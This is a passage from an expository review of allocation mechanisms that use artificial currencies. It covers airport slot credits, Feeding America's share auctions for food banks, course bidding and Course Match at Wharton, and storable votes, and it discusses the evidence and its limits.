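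The last condition matters because a designer that pays sellers more credits than it collects from buyers can create the difference, which it could not do with real money. Issuing new credits reduces everyone else's purchasing power. The share of an airline that holds 100 of 1,000 credits and does not trade would fall from 10 to 8 percent if the designer issued another 250. Kim and colleagues rule this out and guarantee that no airline loses by taking part, but they give up exact truthfulness and, in general, full efficiency.

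The mechanism divides the airlines into subgroups, raises the price in each until demand no longer exceeds that subgroup's capacity, and then charges every airline the lowest of these prices. An airline can affect the common price only if its subgroup has the lowest price or it can push its subgroup's price below the others. Using more subgroups can therefore weaken each airline's influence, but it also makes the subgroups smaller, which gives each airline more effect on the price within its subgroup.

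Kim and colleagues simulated the system for San Francisco International Airport, using the 591 arrivals scheduled for August 20, 2026. In the mild scenario, capacity falls to 39 an hour for four hours. In the severe scenario, the airport closes for two hours and then runs at half capacity until 15:00. They compared the current procedure, which assigns slots in schedule order, with four ways of dividing the initial credits.

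| Slot allocation | Mild: total cost | Severe: total cost | Severe: cancelled flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current procedure | $72,200 | $6.08 million | 30 |
| Equal credits per airline | $42,500 | $5.00 million | 51 |
| Credits by cost of a delay | $25,900 | $5.40 million | 34 |
| Credits by number of seats | $29,800 | $5.35 million | 31 |
| Credits by number of flights | $27,100 | $5.65 million | 33 |

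Trading lowers the total cost in every case, but the best way to divide the credits depends on the weather. Equal credits do worst of the four in the mild scenario and best in the severe one, where the savings come from cancelling 21 more flights than under the current procedure. The simulation counts only a refund of $305 per passenger as the cost of a cancellation. If it also counted rebooking passengers and repositioning crews and aircraft, equal credits would lose some or all of this advantage.

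## Evidence from food banks, course allocation and laboratory experiments

The results for airports and shared servers came from simulations. Feeding America has used an artificial currency in practice since 2005 to divide about 300 million pounds of donated food a year among some 210 regional food banks. Prendergast (2017), who served on the committee that designed the system, describes how it works in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*.

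### The queue before 2005

Under the old system, food banks waited in a queue. A food bank moved up if it had received little food relative to its "Goal Factor", a measure of need based mainly on the number of poor people in its area. At the front, it received an offer of one truckload and had four to six hours to answer. A refused load still counted as food received, because donors wanted their warehouses cleared quickly.

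The queue achieved its aim of giving each client the same weight of food. A food bank with a 1 percent higher Goal Factor received 1.01 percent more food by weight. But Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' food and knew little about the rest. In one recurring example, it offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. Food banks with few local donors would take almost anything, while others had plenty of staples and wanted only cereal or pasta.

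The committee consisted of eight food bank directors, three Feeding America staff and four academics from the University of Chicago. It decided against real money because food banks in rich areas, or with good fund-raisers, would have outbid the rest. Some directors distrusted any kind of market. One of them, John Arnold, told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." He later became one of the new system's most enthusiastic users.

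### How shares work

Each food bank started with shares in proportion to its Goal Factor. Every midnight, Feeding America hands out the shares spent that day in the same proportions. If the food banks spend 10,000 shares, a food bank with 2 percent of the total Goal Factor gets 200. This is the karma design with unequal portions. The number of shares stays constant from day to day, but Feeding America increases it by 5 percent if the yearly supply of food grows by 5 percent. This keeps prices roughly stable, so food banks can use past prices to decide what to bid. Unspent shares keep their value, though a food bank that has accumulated 200,000 gets no more until it spends some.

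Food banks submit sealed bids twice each weekday, and the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Prendergast argued for a second-price auction to reduce strategic bidding, but the other participants found it clearer to pay what they had bid. A food bank therefore has reason to bid less than a load is worth to it, so the system can't test truthful reporting, though it does provide evidence on welfare and fairness.

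Several rules protect small food banks. Feeding America lists all loads at least two hours before bidding closes, and sealed bids prevent large food banks from waiting to outbid others at the last minute. Small food banks can bid jointly for a truckload and split it. Those with a Goal Factor below the median can also borrow shares without interest, because a truckload of cereal may cost more than their whole balance. They repay the loan with at least half of the shares they receive each night. From 2008 to 2011, about 11 percent of winning bids used credit.

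Prices can be negative, down to −2,000 shares, so a food bank can earn shares by collecting a load that nobody wants. Feeding America excludes fresh produce from this rule. Produce is so plentiful that the average price might fall below zero on some days, and the midnight redistribution would then take shares away from everyone. Food banks can also earn shares by auctioning food they already have. They sold about 12 million pounds of food a year this way.

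### What food banks bought

In 64,570 auctions between 2005 and 2011, a pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of produce, although the earlier queue had counted a pound of each as equal.

Prendergast divides food into cheap and expensive types, and calls a food bank "food rich" if it bought more of the expensive types per client than average. The table compares each group's purchases of cheap food with what it would have received under the queue, leaving aside differences in saving.

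| Period used to classify food banks | Food poor | Food rich |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 20% more cheap food | 40% less |
| Two months | 94% more | 58% less |

The larger differences over two months suggest that much of the benefit came from meeting temporary needs, such as restocking an empty warehouse. That fits the theory of repeated allocation, in which agents save their claims for the rounds they value most. However, Prendergast classifies food banks by what they bought in the same two months, so one that happened to win several loads of cereal would count as food rich. Part of the difference may therefore be due to chance.

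The food-rich banks also left more of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for the others. After accounting for this, Prendergast finds that the food-poor banks received 66 percent more cheap food and 10 percent more expensive food than under the queue, while the food-rich banks received less of both.

Some food banks held back from bidding, and Prendergast suggests that this may be because they pay for transport with real money. A food bank with full shelves may not think another load is worth the cost of the trip. Credits that are worthless outside the system would not, on their own, give it a reason to hold back. The system therefore reveals something about absolute need, probably because it combines credits with a real cost.

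### How much the change was worth

Prendergast (2022) estimates in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21 percent, or $115 million a year. Food banks also chose loads closer to home, which saved another $16 million. Small food banks acquired 72 percent more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. In the abstract of a talk with the same title, Prendergast gives a much higher estimate, a gain worth almost another pound for each pound allocated, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the method.

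Donations rose by over 100 million pounds after the change of system. Sales between food banks account for only about 12 million pounds a year. Donors may have given more because Feeding America could now place their food quickly, but the rise in donations is the weakest part of the evidence. Every food bank changed systems at once, so no comparison group stayed in the queue and other causes can't be ruled out.

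A more recent evaluation, Altmann's *Choice by Design*, uses data on 26,617 auctions from 2014 to 2017, with bids from 165 food banks. Unlike Prendergast's data, these data include losing bids. Altmann estimates each food bank's need for different types of food from its bids, then simulates how the old queue would have served the same needs. Compared with the queue, the new system's benefit is equivalent to an additional 105 tons of food a day, or about a third of the daily supply of 320 tons. On average across the simulations, 88 percent of food banks are better off, and none is significantly worse off.

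Altmann then changes the queue into the new system one step at a time:

| Step | Gain in tons of food per day |
|---|---|
| Offer each load to every food bank, instead of about ten | 17 |
| Auction each load, instead of offering it to one food bank after another | 38 |
| Auction the whole day's loads together, instead of one by one | 50 |

Only the second step measures what food banks gain by showing how strongly they want a load. It accounts for 36 percent of the total gain, with a wide margin of error (from 4 to 66 tons). Almost half of the total gain comes from letting food banks see all the day's loads before they choose. A designer might achieve some of that gain without a currency, for example by letting food banks take turns picking from a daily list. Altmann could not compute the equilibrium of such a system, and leaves the value of the artificial money itself as an open question.

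The right to refuse food also matters. When Altmann simulates random allocation in proportion to the Goal Factor, with almost no right to refuse, the result is worse than distributing no food. Food banks have to store whatever arrives, so a load that a food bank can't use is a burden to it.

These estimates also have weaknesses. Altmann assumes that food banks bid optimally, so the study does not test whether they do. To add up the gains, it must also put different food banks' values on a common scale, which it does by assuming that the unexplained variation in how much a food bank values individual loads is equally large for all of them. The data do not directly show how much each food bank needs a food such as pasta, and Feeding America could not see this either.

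The data also contradict the assumption, used in most of the theorems, that a food bank's values in each round are drawn independently of its earlier wins. After a food bank wins a load of one type, its chance of bidding on similar food falls by 35 percent over the following days, while its chance of bidding on other food falls by only 3 percent. The drop is therefore probably due mainly to already having enough similar food, rather than to a shortage of shares. The system seems to work well anyway, but its success does not confirm the theorems' convergence rates.

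Prendergast notes that organisations rarely use currencies like this one, and names two features that helped. Over a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that saves its shares won't have to wait long for something better. Food banks also expect to take part indefinitely, so in the models' terms they are very patient agents with no last round.

### The flaw in bidding points

At business schools, a student typically divides a fixed number of points among the courses on offer. The school then goes through all bids from highest to lowest and accepts each one if the course has a free seat and the student has room in the timetable. *Course Bidding at Business Schools* (Sönmez and Ünver, 2010) shows that this rule relies too heavily on bids, because the school uses them both to decide who has the strongest claim to a seat and to infer which courses a student prefers.

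In their example, a student can take five courses and has 1,001 points. Her favourite course is worth 150 to her, and each of five others is worth 100. She knows her favourite will have empty seats, so she bids 1 point on it. She expects a bid of 200 to win each of the other courses with probability 0.7, and a bid of 250 with probability 0.8.

Her best plan is to bid 200 on all five, which gives an expected utility of 474.8, compared with 470 if she bids 250 on four of them. With probability 0.17, all five bids succeed and fill her timetable before the school reaches her bid of 1 on her favourite course. She then misses that course even though it has free seats. She made no mistake, since bidding more on it would have lowered her chances elsewhere.

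Sönmez and Ünver propose that students rank courses as well as bid on them. Each student first applies to her top-ranked courses. A course that receives too many applications provisionally keeps the highest bidders and rejects the rest, who then apply to the next courses on their lists. This continues until no course rejects anyone. The student in the example would always get her favourite course, and the same bids would be worth 483.2 to her.

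Under this rule, honest rankings are optimal for students who assume they cannot affect prices. Students still have to bid strategically, because they must guess which courses will be expensive. For given bids, every student does at least as well as under any other outcome consistent with market prices. Some outcomes that ignore those prices could still be better for everyone, so the proposal removes one source of waste but does not guarantee efficiency.

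Krishna and Ünver (2008), in *Improving the Efficiency of Course Bidding at Business Schools*, studied the question with field and laboratory experiments. Their field experiment, in spring 2004, compared the bidding system at the University of Michigan's business school with this alternative. Budish, Cachon and colleagues (2017), in *Course Match*, cite both works for the conclusion that auctions with artificial money produce course allocations that are neither efficient nor fair.

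### Course Match at Wharton

Wharton, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, replaced its points auction with Course Match in fall 2013. It has about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses a semester. Instead of bidding, students rate each course from 0 to 100 and can add or subtract value for pairs of courses, for example if they want one of two similar courses but not both. Course Match then looks for a set of prices at which each student can have the best schedule within their budget and no course is too full.

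Budgets within a year group are almost equal. A second-year student gets 5,000 tokens plus a random bonus of at most about 80. The bonus is needed because suitable prices may not exist if budgets are exactly equal. If two identical students want the last seat in a course, either both can afford it or neither can. With slightly different budgets, a price can fall between them. Keeping the differences small also limits envy. In theory, if a student prefers the schedule of someone with an almost equal budget, removing a single course from that schedule would end the envy.

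Leftover tokens in Course Match expire at the end of the semester, partly because Budish and colleagues wanted to avoid giving students a reason to misreport. Course Match therefore shows how well budgets divide many goods at one time, but not whether people save credits sensibly or whether the prospect of future rounds keeps them honest.

In the main run for spring 2014, seven servers took 48 hours to find the prices. The first prices left some courses too full, so the program raised prices and then gave students 10 percent more tokens to spend on seats that had become empty. In the final allocation, empty seats in courses with a positive price made up only 0.07 percent of the value of all seats.

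The table compares the last year of the auction with the first year of Course Match. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Budish and colleagues apply it to the total price of each student's schedule. The survey figures are the shares of students who answered 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Auction | Course Match |
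|---|---|---|
| Second-years with none of the 20 most expensive courses, fall | 32% | 13% |
| The same, spring | 54% | 32% |
| Second-years with three or more of the 40 most expensive courses, fall | 20% | 2% |
| Gini coefficient among second-years, fall | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| The same, spring | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Satisfied with their schedule | 45% | 64% |
| Consider the allocation fair | 28% | 65% |
| Consider the registration system effective | 24% | 53% |

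Course Match spread expensive courses much more evenly than the auction had. Students in the same year had roughly equal budgets under the auction too, so equal budgets alone had not been enough. A student who guessed the auction prices badly could waste points or even end up with no courses. Course Match in effect bids for students once the prices are known, so nobody pays more than necessary or narrowly misses a seat they could afford.

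The survey results need more caution. Only 24 percent of students considered the auction effective in its last year, down from 43 percent in 2010 and 2011. The improvement is 29 percentage points when measured from the auction's last year, but 10 points when measured from those earlier years. Wharton did not ask about fairness and satisfaction with schedules before the auction's final year, so those results have no earlier baseline.

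The price of a schedule is also an imperfect measure of its value. A student whose favourite courses are unpopular gets everything she wants, but her schedule has a low price. Budish and colleagues would have preferred to compare envy under the two systems, but they couldn't work out students' true preferences from the strategic bids in the old one. For the same reason, the field data can't show how much total welfare rose. Wharton also changed several things at once, including how students stated their preferences and how it set prices, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of these changes.

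Honest ratings should be close to optimal in such a large school, because one student among 1,700 hardly affects any price. Budish and colleagues treat the high satisfaction scores as indirect evidence that students managed to express what they wanted, but nobody could check the ratings against true preferences. *Undergraduate Course Allocation* (2024) reports that several other business schools have nevertheless followed Wharton and replaced course bidding with the same underlying mechanism.

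### Storable votes in theory and experiment

Laboratory experiments can supply some of the information missing from field data. Before Wharton adopted Course Match, Budish and Kessler (2016) tested its reporting language in the laboratory and compared envy under Course Match and the auction Wharton then used (*Can Agents “Report Their Types”?*). Experimenters who assign values to participants and pay them accordingly can also calculate the first best exactly.

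Storable votes, which Casella proposed in 2005, are a simple budget that suits such tests. *Linking Decisions and Storable Votes* (Costa, 2010) describes a committee that meets regularly to accept or reject a proposal. Each member gets one new vote per meeting and can save it for a later one, so members can cast more votes on the proposals they care about most.

A committee has two members and holds two meetings. Each member is equally likely to support or oppose a proposal, and the strength of that preference is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A member who gets the preferred outcome gains a payoff equal to that strength. A coin toss decides ties, including when nobody votes.

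- A saved vote raises a member's chance of getting the preferred outcome at the second meeting by 1/4, whether or not the other member has also saved one. The average strength of preference is 1/2, so a saved vote is worth 1/8.
- A vote at the first meeting raises that chance by 1/4 if the other member votes, and by 1/2 if the other abstains.
- In equilibrium, each member votes at the first meeting if the strength of preference is above 0.37, and otherwise saves the vote.

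The two members together get an expected 1.55 over the two meetings, compared with 1.50 under ordinary voting and 1.67 at the first best. Storable votes therefore achieve about a quarter of the possible improvement.

In a later variant, members cast a regular vote at every meeting and have one bonus vote to use when they like. The bonus vote raises a member's chance of winning by 1/4 at either meeting, whatever the other member does. A member therefore does best to use it at the first meeting if the strength of their preference there is above 1/2. Total utility rises to 1.56, and neither member has to predict what the other will do.

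If both members use a threshold of 0.3 or 0.7 instead of the exact threshold of 0.5, they still get 84 percent of the improvement over ordinary voting. If they use the bonus vote at random, the improvement disappears. Good results in an experiment would therefore show that participants cast more votes when they cared more, but would be weak evidence that they had worked out the equilibrium. An experimenter has to examine the individual votes to tell whether they had.

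For two voters, Casella's theory predicts that storable votes always raise expected welfare. With more voters, according to Costa, the gain persists if the committee is large enough, its preferences are not too polarised, or it meets enough times. Casella's 2008 working paper, which combines theory with experiments, considers a chair who sets the order of the agenda. The order can reveal where the chair plans to use the bonus vote, which reduces competition on those decisions. The chair may gain from this, but total welfare could rise or fall.

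### Testing karma against random allocation

Random allocation is a natural baseline for karma. Elokda and colleagues point out that choosing drivers at random can keep a priority lane fully used, but does not account for which drivers are in a hurry. Feeding America's switch from a queue to bidding was close to a test of karma against this baseline, since the queue offered food banks more or less random loads. The test was imperfect because food banks could refuse loads under the queue, and the new system added daily batches as well as bidding.

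A laboratory experiment can isolate the effect of karma by keeping everything else the same, but the size of the gain will depend on the values the experimenter chooses. Suppose two participants compete for one good in each round. If each values it at 1 or 1.5 with equal chance, a perfect allocation is 10 percent better than a random one. If each values it at 10 in one round out of ten and at 1 otherwise, a perfect allocation is 43 percent better. Participants who achieved half of the possible gain would therefore improve on random allocation by 5 percent in the first experiment and 21 percent in the second. This makes the share of the possible gain a better basis for comparing treatments than the percentage improvement over random allocation.

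An experiment with paid participants also provides little evidence on whether the public would accept karma, although public acceptance is one of the main arguments for it. Elokda and colleagues use New York's congestion charge to illustrate the resistance to real prices. The economist William Vickrey developed congestion pricing for the city's subway in 1952, but Manhattan began charging drivers only in January 2025, at a peak price of $9 instead of the proposed $15. Feeding America faced resistance even to artificial prices. It let food banks practise with simulated bids for three months and offered to bid on behalf of any that found the auctions intimidating. By 2017, food banks had used that offer only when their directors took short holidays.
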